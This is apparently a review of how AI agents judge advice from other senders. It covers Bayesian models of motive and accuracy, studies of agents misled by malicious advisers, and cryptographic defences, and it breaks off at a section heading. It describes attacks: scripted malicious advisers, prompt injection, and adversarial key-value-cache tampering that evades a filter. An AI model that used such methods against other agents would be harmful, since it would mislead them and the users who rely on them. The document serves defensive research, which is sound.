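Finally, the receiver estimates how likely this sender would have been to send this message if the advice were good, and how likely if it were bad. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely the advice is to be good. If it is unsure about λ or R_S, it averages over their possible values.

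Suppose, for example, that an agent recommends package A over package B. Exactly one of them suits the receiver, and each is equally likely to be the right one. The right package is worth 1 to the receiver and the wrong one 0. The sender may also earn a commission worth 1 if the receiver picks A. Assume that a trusting receiver would pick whichever package the sender recommends, and that β is 4.

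| Sender | Chance of recommending A if A is right | Chance if A is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Receiver's belief in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5, no commission | 0.88 | 0.12 | 7.4 | 88% |
| λ = 0.5, commission | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 66% |
| λ = 0.9, commission | 0.98 | 0.04 | 25 | 96% |
| λ = 0, commission | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 | 50% |

Statisticians say that the commission "explains away" the recommendation. Without a commission, the obvious reason to recommend A is that it is the right package. A commission on A gives the sender a reason to recommend it whether or not it is right, so the recommendation is weaker evidence. The effect almost disappears if the sender is very benevolent, while a purely selfish sender with a commission gives the receiver no information. In an example from Oktar and colleagues, a juror should give more weight to an eyewitness, who usually has little at stake,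 than to a defendant, who gains from an acquittal whether guilty or not.

A simple rule of thumb would be to distrust anyone who profits from their advice. The model departs from that rule when payoffs are shared. Suppose sellers pay large commissions only on packages that tend to work well. The commission is then evidence about the package. The model represents this with a correlation ρ between the two rewards. When ρ is positive, and R_S is either 0 or 1,

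P(R_L = 1) = (1 − ρ) × 0.5 + ρ × R_S.

With ρ at 0.6, a commission raises the receiver's starting belief in package A to 80%, and the lack of one lowers it to 20%. Combined with the likelihood ratios for λ = 0.5 in the table, this leaves the receiver 89% sure of A if the sender earns a commission and 65% sure if it doesn't. The commission still weakens the recommendation, but it is now strong enough evidence for A to more than make up for that.

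The model makes two assumptions that matter a good deal for AI agents. First, it assumes that the sender knows which option is best for the receiver, so it would give nearly full weight to software advice from a devoted friend who knows nothing about software. (Models that combine motive with competence belong to the case for estimating honesty and accuracy separately.) Second, it assumes that the sender expects the receiver to be trusting. A sender that expected suspicion might choose its words differently, and the economic theory of strategic communication starts from that possibility.

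### Tests on people

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths tested the model in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*. In the first experiment, 626 people in the United States judged recommendations of a credit card, a house or a medicine. In the credit card scenario, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and stood to earn a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000, which made 16 combinations. The other two scenarios had the same structure. Participants also rated how much each adviser cared about them and how attractive each bonus was, and the researchers used these ratings as inputs to the model.

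People trusted advice less as the bonus grew, and the drop was smaller for advisers they thought benevolent. Across the 16 combinations, the correlation between the model's predictions and the average answers was .96 for credit cards, .94 for houses and .99 for medicines. Individual answers were noisier, with a mean correlation of .60.

A much cruder rule predicted people's answers about as well as the model did. Subtracting the size of the incentive from the adviser's benevolence explained the same share of the variation in those answers (about 32%) and fit slightly better by a standard measure. The first experiment therefore can't show that people do anything more sophisticated than trust advisers less when they profit.

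The second experiment, with 555 people, could distinguish the model from the crude rule because it tied the two sides' payoffs together, for example by splitting the referral bonus equally between the adviser and the person who signed up. People now trusted advice more as the bonus grew. In all three scenarios, the model's predictions had a .96 correlation with people's average answers, while the crude rule's correlation was negative. A rule that added the incentive instead of subtracting it would have fitted this experiment but failed the first one. The researchers excluded 83 people who had not understood that the payoffs were linked, so the result applies to people who know how the incentives work.

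People do worse when they have to discover the motive for themselves. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2026), people guessed the size and position of a hidden rectangle from clues. Some clue-givers were helpful, some picked clues at random, and some chose true clues to mislead. Participants usually noticed when a clue-giver was unhelpful. But they assumed helpful intent unless feedback showed otherwise, and even with feedback they did not fully correct for it. A receiver is much better off knowing about the commission than having to guess it from the advice.

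### Language models as judges of motive

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on language models in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are long superseded, so the general pattern matters more than the exact results.

One test adapted for language models a counting game that Watson and Morgan devised for people in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* A player makes an estimate, then sees either advice from another player or a secretly observed copy of that player's own answer. Only the advice could be meant to mislead, because the other player doesn't expect the answer to be seen. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their estimates further towards the observed answer than towards the advice. When they reasoned step by step, they moved further in every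 condition, often more than 60% of the way to the other player's number, whereas people move about a third of the way.

Wu's team also gave ten language models the vignettes about credit cards, houses and medicines. They compared each language model's judgement of the product with what the rational model would infer from that language model's ratings of the adviser and the incentive. The four leading conventional language models matched these inferences closely, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.91. Three models trained to reason at length had lower correlations, with DeepSeek-R1 at only 0.33.

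The researchers then tested three models on real advertising, using 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos with the brand names removed. They asked the models how good the product was, how trustworthy the channel was and how much the channel gained from the sponsorship. Correlations with the rational model were all below 0.2, and some were about zero. Telling the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the highest correlation to 0.31. Correlations were lower for long transcripts than for short ones, which suggests that other material in the transcript made the models less likely to take motive into account.

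Part of the fall may come from the material rather than the models. The vignettes range from a romantic partner with nothing to gain to a stranger with $1,000 at stake, while every YouTube segment comes from a paid stranger, so motives vary less. The correlations also measure only whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. A model that trusted every channel completely and rated every product highly would be reasonably consistent but give poor buying advice.

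More recent work supports the same conclusion. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) tested 40 configurations of open-weight models on messages from Werewolf, a party game in which a hidden minority, the werewolves, tries to deceive everyone else. Models that trusted an accuser accepted the accusation without considering that the accuser might be mistaken or lying. Even when models distrusted the accuser, they tended to shift towards believing the accusation. Under rational vigilance this is a mistake, because an accusation from a likely werewolf should, if anything, make the accused look more innocent.

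### Agents under good and bad advice

Robinson and colleagues measured agents' actions, not just their judgements. They tested six recent models (Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8) in three environments. In Web Navigation, an agent follows links between pages taken from real websites to find a safe download of a video game, while some pages carry viruses. In Online Commerce, it picks the best of four second-hand listings, one of which is a scam. In Code Merging, it picks which of four proposed code changes fixes a security flaw. Web Navigation had only four tasks, and the other two environments had ten each.

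Another model, GPT-5, sent the agent advice at every step. It always had access to the right answer and was instructed either to help the agent or to mislead it. The agent was told only that an outside adviser was making suggestions.

| Tasks solved (%) | No adviser | Malicious adviser | Good adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Navigation | 79.2 | 29.2 | 83.3 |
| Online Commerce | 67.8 | 21.7 | 91.7 |
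| Code Merging | 66.7 | 40.8 | 98.3 |
| Average | 71.2 | 30.6 | 91.1 |

Malicious advice lowered the agents' scores by 40.6 percentage points on average, while good advice raised them by 19.9. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 75% to zero in Web Navigation but only from 70% to 60% in Code Merging. Web Navigation had four tasks, each worth 25 points, so the figures for single models mean little. But malicious advice lowered every model's score in every environment. Models that did better alone did not reliably do better under malicious advice, but with only 18 pairs of scores, the comparison could have missed a moderate link.

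The agents could usually tell bad advice from good when asked. Robinson's team had them rate the advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). Malicious advice averaged −0.47 and good advice averaged 0.54. The researchers conclude that the agents can evaluate advice but don't do so unprompted because they trust the adviser too readily.

Their remedy is a "vigilance harness", a program around the model that forces the evaluation to happen. It splits the decision into three queries that cannot see each other's text. One extracts the recommended action from the adviser's message. Another rates that action without seeing the message, so the adviser's arguments cannot sway it. The last chooses the action that the agent would take on its own. The harness keeps an estimate of the adviser, again called λ, which starts at 0.5. After each rating v it applies Bayes'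 rule as in the earlier example, with (1 + v)/2 as the likelihood for a benevolent adviser and the remainder for a malicious one, and moves λ part of the way towards the resulting probability:

new λ = λ + α × |v| × (probability − λ).

If a piece of advice is rated −0.5, and λ and α are both 0.5, the likelihood of that rating is 0.25 for a benevolent adviser and 0.75 for a malicious one. With even prior odds, the probability that the adviser is benevolent is then 0.25. λ changes by 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.5) = −0.0625 and falls to 0.4375, so one piece of fairly bad advice lowers the estimate only slightly.

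When the adviser and the agent favour different actions, the harness chooses the adviser's action only if λ is larger than τ, an estimate of how often the agent succeeds alone.

Under malicious advice, the harness raised performance by 36.4 points, almost to the level of an agent with no adviser. Under good advice, it lowered performance by 17.2 points. A much simpler remedy was to add a sentence warning the agent that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative. This raised performance by 18.1 points under malicious advice and lowered it by 15.6 points under good advice. The harness also doesn't require anyone to reveal afterwards whether the advice was right, so it can work where methods that count past successes cannot.

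### What the harness gains, and how

The harness seems to protect agents mainly by making them ignore advisers. With λ starting at 0.5 and α at 0.5, one message can move λ no lower than 0.25 and no higher than 0.75. An agent with a τ of 0.8 will therefore never follow a new adviser's first message against its own judgement, and an agent with a τ of 0.2 will always follow it. At a τ of 0.7, which is close to the agents' average success rate, an agent will follow the first message only if its rating is about 0.9 or higher. The results are consistent with this, since agents with τ fixed at 0.2 solved every shopping and coding task under good advice and none under malicious advice.

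With the harness, agents solved 66.9% of tasks under malicious advice and 73.9% under good advice, compared with 71.2% for an agent with no adviser. If half of all advisers were malicious, an agent using the harness would do about as well by ignoring all advice. Based on these averages, the harness beats both ordinary trust and ignoring all advice only if between 32% and 39% of advisers are malicious. The experiments are too small to estimate those limits precisely, but the harness in its present form seems to have a narrow range of uses.

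A different value of τ might widen it. With τ at 0.5, the harness follows a first message whenever the recommended action looks better than neutral. At this setting, agents solved about 57% of shopping and coding tasks with malicious advice and 97% with good advice, compared with 67% when working alone. The same setting did badly in Web Navigation, where agents gave even good links an average rating of 0.05, perhaps because every page looked dangerous.

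### Bad advice without bad intentions

The more basic objection is that the harness does not measure motive. It rates the recommended action and, if the action looks bad, treats the adviser as probably malicious. An honest agent that has misread the code will recommend the same bad change as a saboteur, get the same rating and lose the same amount of trust. After three messages rated −0.5, λ falls to about 0.33 in both cases. The warning sentence also overlooks honest mistakes, since it mentions only helpful and manipulative recommendations. Robinson's experiments could not show how much harm it does to treat mistakes as malice, because every adviser knew the right answer and none made an honest mistake.

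The agent is right to reject bad advice in the decision at hand whatever the reason for it, but that is no argument for weighting by honesty or motive. If the reason doesn't matter, λ is just an estimate of how useful the adviser's messages are, and the harness weights by accuracy, with the receiver judging the accuracy itself. The reason does matter for how the receiver should treat the adviser afterwards. It should distrust a saboteur on every subject and perhaps warn others about it, but it should tell an honest adviser about the mistake and keep listening to it on subjects it knows.

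Because the receiver marks the answers itself, the harness also depends on how well the receiver can judge them. When an adviser knows better than the receiver, the receiver can mistake good advice for bad and trust the adviser less. In an additional test on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the agents were worse at recognising harmful moves, and the warning sentence worked better than the harness. The harness is least dependable on problems an agent judges badly, which are also the problems where the agent most needs advice.

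Oktar and colleagues' model avoids some of this because it takes incentives as an input rather than inferring them from the quality of the advice. Before reading a message, the receiver can already know, for example, that the sender earns a commission. But the model doesn't account for honest mistakes either.

### Charitable readers

Language models may also be poor at suspecting anyone. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) compared the motives that models and people attribute to a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. The people's answers came from an earlier study by other researchers. When the physician reported the colleague, four recent Claude models rated the physician higher than people did on concern for others (by 0.59 to 1.59 points on a six-point scale), lower on self-interest,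 and lower on the wish to harm the colleague (by 0.08 to 1.71 points).

The gap was wider when nobody suggested possible motives. In a similar story about an insurance company, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people wrote that the employee wanted to harm or embarrass his colleagues, depending on what he did with the information. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, gave such a motive in at most 1% of its answers. Adding a sentence that gave the employee a grudge raised Gemma's figure to between 55% and 93%, so the model could attribute malice when the story gave a reason for it.

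Wu and Shi also tested whether Gemma's stated ratings understated its suspicion. They trained simple detectors to read each motive from the model's internal activity and compared the readings with the ratings. The two matched for self-interest and the wish to harm, so instructing the model to be more frank would probably not make it express more suspicion. For duty and concern for others, the stated ratings were higher than the internal readings.

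The study can't show that the models are wrong and people right, because nobody knows a fictional physician's true motives. People may be too cynical about whistleblowers. Judging a whistleblower also differs from judging a seller's agent, so the habit may not carry over. If it does, it would be a problem for a receiver that weights messages by motive, because a sender with a bad motive will not disclose it.

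The natural remedy is to tell the receiver what the sender's incentives are, as in the vignettes. That information has to come from someone other than the sender, because the receiver can't verify a message like "I earn nothing from this," and a sender on commission has the most to gain from sending it.

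## The case for estimating honesty and accuracy separately

Some designers want the receiver to estimate a sender's honesty (h) and accuracy (a) separately, and to combine the estimates only when deciding how much to believe a particular message. They think that weighting by accuracy alone or by motive alone discards information the receiver needs.

The main argument for separate estimates is that lies and errors call for different responses, so a single score may predict well on average without helping the receiver decide what to do about a sender. A single score can also give particular messages the wrong weight, sometimes by a large factor.

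### Competence and willingness

The distinction is older than AI agents. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, reviewed research on why people at work trust each other and reduced many reasons to three. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good for the person who is trusting, apart from any profit. Integrity is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable, including matching deeds to words.

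Mayer and his co-authors argue that ability, integrity and benevolence can vary independently, using the example of an employee choosing a mentor. A capable mentor of high integrity who has no attachment to the employee might hear about the employee's mistakes and use them to help the company. A devoted mentor who doesn't understand the company might tell the wrong person about them and do serious damage. The employee could not tell from an overall rating of each mentor what to keep from which one.

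Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone brought this approach to software agents in the late 1990s. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000), they argue that trust is more than the estimated probability that someone will do what is needed, against economists and game theorists who treat it as only that probability. They concede that the word would be redundant if trust were only a probability, but the probability must be based on something. A father who wonders whether a young man is safe company for his daughter asks about the man's character and education. A theory that contains only the final probability can't explain why those facts matter and the colour of the man's car doesn't.

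Their own formula is

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness,

where each factor is how sure the trusting agent is that the other agent will have the chance to act, can act and will act. If the opportunity is certain, an ability of 0.9 and a willingness of 0.6 give 0.54, and so do an ability of 0.6 and a willingness of 0.9. Castelfranchi and Falcone point out that the remedies differ. Training may help an agent that lacks ability, while an agent that lacks willingness needs a reason to act.

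The product fits tasks better than messages. An unwilling agent will not do the job, but a dishonest sender may still say something true.

Robert Demolombe's logic of trust distinguishes a sender's sincerity, competence and validity. *An argumentation-based approach for reasoning about trust in information sources* (Amgoud and Demolombe, 2014) explains that a sender is sincere about a claim if it makes the claim only when it believes it, and competent if it believes the claim only when it is true. The sender is valid if it makes the claim only when it is true. Sincerity and competence together imply validity, but validity implies neither. For example, a doctor may pass on a correct diagnosis from a trusted assistant without being competent to make one. Similarly, an agent can build an excellent record by relaying another agent's answers, but that record is little evidence of what it would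 say on its own.

The logic also covers what a receiver can infer from silence. A sender is "cooperative" if it reports whatever it believes, and "complete" if it reports whatever is true. If a building's guard is complete about lift failures, residents who hear nothing can infer that the lift works. The publisher's agent may be sincere and competent when it mentions three clean installs and omits the copied passwords, but it is not cooperative, so the receiver should infer nothing from its silence about security.

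*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of Joan, whom people may generally trust about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. She knows just as much about prints in both cases, and only her interest has changed. A receiver with a single score for Joan on Japanese prints has no principled way to adjust it, but one with two estimates can lower the estimate of her honesty, h, without changing the estimate of her accuracy, a.

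### Two parameters and the package

Suppose the sender has a stake in the package. With probability h it reports what it believes, and its belief is right with probability a whether the package is safe or not. Otherwise it says "safe" regardless. Then

P("safe" | safe) = ha + (1 − h)

P("safe" | unsafe) = h(1 − a) + (1 − h).

If a is 0.9 and h is 0.6, these probabilities are 0.94 and 0.46. The message "safe" therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2, which raises a receiver's probability that the message is true from 50% to 67%.

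The sender says "unsafe" only when reporting honestly. The probability of this message is ha, or 0.54, if the package is unsafe, and h(1 − a), or 0.06, if it is safe, which is a ratio of 9 to 1 in favour of danger. The h cancels from this ratio, leaving a / (1 − a). A less honest sender therefore makes statements against its interest less often, but the weight each one deserves depends only on the sender's accuracy.

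A single reliability score can't express this. If half of all packages are safe, this sender is right 74% of the time. If nine in ten are safe, it is right 90% of the time, exactly like a fully honest sender with the same accuracy. Using the overall score as the sender's reliability for both messages gives these likelihood ratios:

| Message | Two estimates | One score, half of packages safe | One score, nine in ten safe |
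|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" (in favour of safety) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 9.0 |
| "Unsafe" (in favour of danger) | 9.0 | 2.8 | 9.0 |

The receiver gives a warning less than a third of its proper weight in the middle column, and an endorsement more than four times its proper weight in the last column.

Defenders of the accuracy position can fairly reply that they already advise the receiver to keep separate error rates for safe and unsafe packages. As long as the sender's interest stays the same, those two rates reproduce both likelihood ratios without any mention of honesty. But suppose the sender now reviews a competitor's package and says "unsafe" whenever it is dishonest. *MITRA* (Staab and Muller, 2010), a general scheme for trust and reputation systems, distinguishes such "defamation" from "misleading propaganda" in a sender's own favour. "Unsafe" now has a likelihood ratio of 2 and "safe" has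 one of 9, so the old error rates are badly wrong and the receiver has to start counting again. A receiver with separate estimates of h and a only has to reverse the assumed direction of the lie.

That requires knowing which answer benefits the sender. Also, h cancels only if dishonest senders never give the warning. If they say "unsafe" 5% of the time regardless of the facts, the ratio falls from 9 to 7, and at 20% it falls to about 4.4. A dishonest sender that notices how much weight its warnings are given has a reason to issue a few.

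The result also depends on how the sender lies. A saboteur that wants the receiver to be wrong, whichever way that is, would report the opposite of what it believes. Its reliability is

r = ha + (1 − h)(1 − a),

which is 0.58 for the same values of h and a. Both messages then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, so a single score gives both the right weight. It still hides the fault, because swapping the values of h and a leaves r unchanged. Better information can even make such a sender worse. If h is 0.3, raising a from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers r from 0.46 to 0.34. Sellers and their agents usually have a preferred answer, so the first model probably describes them better.

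### Matching the response to the fault

Two senders each say the package is "safe", and each message has a likelihood ratio of about 2. One sender is always honest but right only two times in three. The other has an accuracy of 0.9 and an honesty of 0.6. The receiver asks both to examine the package again from scratch, and both again say "safe".

For the honest sender, the two messages together have a ratio of 4, which takes even odds to 80%. For the other sender, the second message raises the ratio only from 2.04 to 2.18, assuming that if it lied about this package the first time, it lies again. Perfect accuracy would raise the ratio of its first message only to 2.5, while perfect honesty would raise it to 9. Removing this sender's stake in the answer would therefore be more worthwhile than buying it better tools.

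A receiver can also limit its trust in a mistaken sender to subjects the sender understands. *Belief Revision and Trust* (Hunter, 2014) describes a patient whose doctor diagnoses a throat infection and adds that the diamond in the patient's necklace is fake. Hunter's method groups together the possible situations that the receiver doesn't trust the sender to tell apart. The patient trusts the doctor to tell sick from well, but not a diamond from a fake. The patient should therefore reduce "sick, and the diamond is fake" to "sick", and go on believing that the diamond is real. Similarly, if an agent that knows software licences but not security reported on both, the receiver would accept only what it said about the licence.

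Hunter notes that deceit would need different formal methods. One reason is that a liar can be unreliable on the subjects it knows best. The appropriate responses to deceit are to change the sender's incentives, for example by using a reviewer that earns no commission, or to exclude the sender.

A receiver that excludes the partly dishonest sender loses that sender's warnings, which are still 9-to-1 evidence. A single score would not show this loss. If the sender can do no harm in other ways, the receiver may do better to ignore its endorsements and keep listening for its warnings.

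Some messages that turn out to be false deserve no penalty. For example, an agent may have correctly called a package safe the day before an attacker altered it. Staab and Muller observe that a receiver that misunderstands why something went wrong can count an excusable failure as evidence of untrustworthiness.

### Inferring knowledge and helpfulness together

A receiver that doesn't know h and a has to estimate them while working out whether the message is true. *Epistemic trust* (Shafto, Eaves and colleagues, 2012) models how young children might do this when adults tell them the names of objects, by estimating the informant's knowledge and helpfulness. Helpfulness is closer to benevolence than to honesty, but an unhelpful informant in this model tries to make the child believe something false.

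The informant first forms a belief about the right name, then chooses what to say:

P(name given | truth, knowledge, helpfulness) = sum over beliefs of P(name given | belief, helpfulness) × P(belief | truth, knowledge).

A knowledgeable informant always believes the right name, and an ignorant one believes a name picked at random. A helpful informant favours the name most likely to lead the child to share its belief, and an unhelpful one does the opposite. From the name the informant gives, the child uses Bayes' rule to jointly infer the right name, the informant's knowledge and its helpfulness. If the child already knows the right name, the message only provides evidence about the informant.

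Shafto and colleagues compared the model with four experiments that other researchers had run on children. In one, an informant looked under two cups, so the child could see that it knew where a sweet was. Four-year-olds always chose the cup it pointed to. After an experimenter warned them that the informant always told lies, they chose the other cup about 77% of the time. A child who considered only knowledge would have kept trusting the informant, since it had looked. Across the four experiments, the model's predictions correlated at 0.82 with the four-year-olds' choices, and Shafto and colleagues found that neither knowledge nor intent alone could account for the results.

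The evidence from the sweet experiment is weaker than that figure suggests. For that experiment, the researchers set the model's starting beliefs by hand to assume a knowledgeable and deceptive informant, so the model was almost certain to predict a reversal. The informant also always lied, which is much easier to handle than an informant that lies only when it benefits from lying.

Three-year-olds kept trusting the supposed liar. The model reproduced this when it started with a stronger presumption that people are helpful (0.9 instead of 0.6, and harder to shift). Shafto's team acknowledges that the children may not have understood the word "liar". But the model shows how a receiver that starts out sure enough of other people's good intentions can update correctly on an explicit warning and still believe the liar. Wu and Shi's finding that language models interpret motives charitably suggests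 that AI agents may have a similar problem.

The model can also infer who is knowledgeable from agreement among informants, even when no one reveals the truth. Ignorant informants are unlikely to pick the same wrong name by chance, so the majority is probably right and its members are probably knowledgeable. This inference fails when informants collude, or when agents built on the same underlying model make the same mistakes.

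### When a message is surprising

If a sender reports that a package used by millions is malicious, the receiver has reason both to worry about the package and to doubt the sender. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, studied how to confirm a hypothesis with instruments that are not fully reliable. Their later model of testimony updates belief in the claim and in the sender's reliability together, as Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) describe in *Formal models of source reliability*.

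The model assumes that a source is either perfectly reliable or says things at random. Let T be the receiver's trust, meaning the probability that the source is reliable. Let P be the prior probability of the claim, and q the chance that a random source would make it. After the source makes the claim,

new trust = P × T / (P × T + (1 − T) × q).

Trust in a sender falls whenever its claim is less likely to be true (P) than a random source is to make it (q). For example, the receiver might give the popular package a 5% chance of being malicious, trust each of several independent senders at 60%, and set q at 0.5.

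| Senders reporting that the package is malicious | Belief that it is malicious | Trust in the first sender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 60% |
| One | 17% | 13% |
| Two | 46% | 34% |
| Three | 77% | 58% |
| Four | 93% | 70% |

The first report makes the receiver more worried about the package and much less confident in the sender. As other agents confirm the report, the receiver's trust in the first sender rises above where it started. A receiver that lowered its trust after the first report and never revisited it would permanently penalise whichever agent was first to spot an attack.

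Agreement on something improbable can be especially convincing. Bovens and Hartmann's chapter *Testimony* (2003) calls this reasoning "too odd not to be true". Suppose two independent senders name the same package as the source of a leak. Each has a 50% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable sender picks a package at random. With two equally likely suspects, the receiver should be 90% sure the senders are right. With 100, it should be 99% sure, even though each package was much less likely to be the source at the start, because two senders picking at random would rarely choose the same package out of 100.

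Bovens and Hartmann's model leaves out liars. Merdes and colleagues suggest that this may make a receiver's beliefs more accurate if systematic liars are rare, because the receiver never mistakes an honest source for one. Erik Olsson's rival model allows for sources that are consistently wrong, but a receiver that expects a source to be wrong treats each of its reports as evidence for the opposite, even if the source is honest. Liars may be too common to ignore among agents that sell things to each other.

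The model also uses one number for trust, so unlike the two-parameter model, it can't show whether to doubt the sender's honesty or its accuracy. If the sender with a stake says "safe" about a package that the receiver thinks has only a 10% chance of being safe, the probability that the sender is reporting honestly falls from 60% to 21%. If the sender says "unsafe" about the popular package, the receiver has no reason to suspect a lie, because a dishonest sender would have said "safe". The chance that the package is malicious rises only from 5% to 32%, so the sender is sincere but probably mistaken.

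In both models, as in the vigilance harness, the receiver uses its own beliefs to judge the sender, so a mistaken receiver will lower its trust in the senders that could correct it. Merdes and colleagues simulated Bovens and Hartmann's model and Olsson's, and concluded that neither solves the underlying problem of how to establish trust in testimony.

### Two estimates from little evidence

Critics object that most receivers have too little evidence to estimate one parameter, let alone two. If nine packages in ten are safe, the sender in the example says "unsafe" about 11 times in 100. A receiver with 20 marked messages therefore has only about two warnings from which to judge how reliable the sender's warnings are. If it also keeps separate figures for each subject and each kind of stake, most of its categories will be empty. Sperber and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting trust to the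 topic, the audience and the circumstances takes people a lot of mental effort, so they often settle for a general impression. A program can easily store thousands of estimates, but it still needs evidence for each one.

Castelfranchi and Falcone answer that beliefs about competence and willingness can come from observation, reasoning, reputation and what others say, as well as from past dealings. An AI agent could estimate *a* from a sender's results on test questions in which the sender had no stake, and *h* from the sender's incentives, as in the rational vigilance model. Neither estimate requires the receiver to sort the sender's past false messages into lies and errors, which may be impossible from the record alone.

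Shafto and colleagues offer a little evidence that two parameters are not always too many to fit. They fitted the model's starting assumptions about knowledge and helpfulness to one experiment and used them to predict another, then did the reverse. The errors grew only modestly. But they fitted general assumptions to the averaged choices of many children, which is easier than estimating one sender's honesty from a few messages.

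The extra parameter also matters less often than the objection implies, because the receiver needs a good estimate of honesty, h, only for messages that suit the sender. If the sender has nothing to gain from either answer, the receiver can usually set h close to 1, which reduces the model to a single estimate of accuracy, a. If the sender has a stake but gives a warning that goes against its own interest, the weight of that warning still depends only on a.

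For those messages, guessing the sender's honesty too low or too high can lead to bad decisions. A receiver that assumes an honesty of 0.6 for a fully honest sender gives "safe" a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 9 and rejects safe packages. One that assumes full honesty when h is 0.6 installs malicious packages. If a malicious package would do nine times as much harm as a safe one would do good, a receiver that has to guess should choose a low value for h.

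## The case for relying on proof and incentives

Designers who hold this position consider estimates of honesty and accuracy unreliable because an AI agent's character is much less settled than a person's. The agent's owner can replace the underlying model overnight, run a thousand copies under different names, or abandon a name with a bad record. Outsiders can also change its behaviour through prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. This can turn an honest agent against the receiver mid-conversation. These designers would rather have the sender prove its claim, or make lying unprofitable.

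Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, make this case in a comparison of the protocols that agents with different owners use to deal with each other. They distinguish six grounds for trust:

| Ground | What the receiver relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | A signed credential, such as a certificate from a safety auditor | The issuer may be careless, or the agent may have changed since |
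| Claim | The sender's description of itself | Nobody has checked it |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what the sender did | It is expensive and covers only what a designer can specify exactly |
| Stake | Money that the sender loses if it misbehaves | Somebody has to detect the misbehaviour |
| Reputation | Other agents' ratings | Colluding agents can fake ratings, and newcomers have none |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what an agent can do | The limits also get in the way of useful work |

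Hu and Rong conclude that none of these is enough alone. They recommend requiring proof and stakes for any action that could do serious harm, and accepting weaker grounds when little is at risk. A receiver that is only reading about a package might accept the publisher's description of what it does, but demand much more before installing it on a machine that handles payments. Hu and Rong base their ranking on analysis, not experiments.

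Existing protocols provide only part of this. Google's A2A protocol relies mainly on agents' own claims about their skills, which each agent publishes on a card. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds signed mandates, which show that a user authorised a purchase. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, has one registry for checks backed by stakes and another for ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that the standard leaves users to combine the ratings themselves. According to Mao and colleagues, ERC-8004 was still a draft with limited use in early 2026, and AP2 had no widely adopted implementation.

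### What signatures and attestations prove

A digital signature on the message "This package is safe" proves that the holder of a particular key signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The signature stops impostors and makes it hard for the sender to deny the message later. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) describes a prototype in which agents prove their identities at the start of a conversation and exchange credentials signed by third parties. The receiver can learn more from a credential than from a signature alone, but then has to judge the honesty and accuracy of whoever issued it.

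Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, and sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program. A zero-knowledge proof can show, without revealing the data, that a computation followed a stated procedure. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that uses sealed areas to settle disputes. A committee reruns the disputed computation and compares the output with the original byte by byte, and the provider loses money if a large enough majority finds a mismatch. This deters providers from charging for an expensive model while running a cheap one.

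None of these methods shows that the content is true. If a model wrongly classifies the package's code as safe, the committee will rerun it and get exactly the same wrong answer. Hu and Rong write that "proofs guarantee integrity, not alignment". Similarly, an AP2 mandate proves that the user authorised the payment, but not that the agent had a good reason to buy.

A proof can cover a message's content when the message makes a claim about a computation, such as that a package passes a given set of tests. The receiver can then check the claim with little computation. The claim that a package is safe is much broader, and nobody knows how to state it in a form that a proof could cover.

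### Signing a message that nobody can read

Agents built on the same model can exchange something richer than text, their key-value caches. A key-value cache is a large block of numbers in which a model stores intermediate results as it reads and writes, and one agent can send it directly to another. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) studied a system in which several specialists each hold part of the evidence for a question. Each sends a coordinator its cache and a short readable statement.

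Sharing caches helped the coordinator answer more accurately. With the small model Qwen3-4B, it answered 33.8% of 65 questions exactly right, compared with 23.1% when it received only text. That difference could be chance, but on 7,405 questions from another benchmark, the same model scored 45.0% with caches and 24.4% with text.

It also made the system easier to sabotage. Replacing part of one specialist's cache with random numbers cut the coordinator's accuracy to nearly zero, and a verifier that read only the visible statements missed the tampering. A filter for caches with abnormally large numbers caught crude versions of the attack. But an attacker with full access to the model could search for damaging numbers of normal size, which reduced accuracy from 32.3% to 7.7% without setting off the filter.

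Brito and Baquero's remedy is a keyed code, which works much like a signature between parties that share a secret. The code ties the cache to the specialist, the session, the model and the readable statement. The check accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 that had been altered after the specialist handed them over. Brito and Baquero acknowledge that it does not detect a specialist that corrupts its own cache and then signs it.

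Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, try to close this gap by hiding a secret pattern in the numbers themselves. Their detector found the pattern in all 1,500 marked caches, with no false positives. They argue that a compromised sender can't produce a valid pattern without the key. But every sender holds its own key, and they concede that their method only partly covers a sender that corrupts its work and then marks it again. The gap is probably permanent, because verifying who sent a message can't rule out that the sender is lying.

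### Signals that cost a liar more

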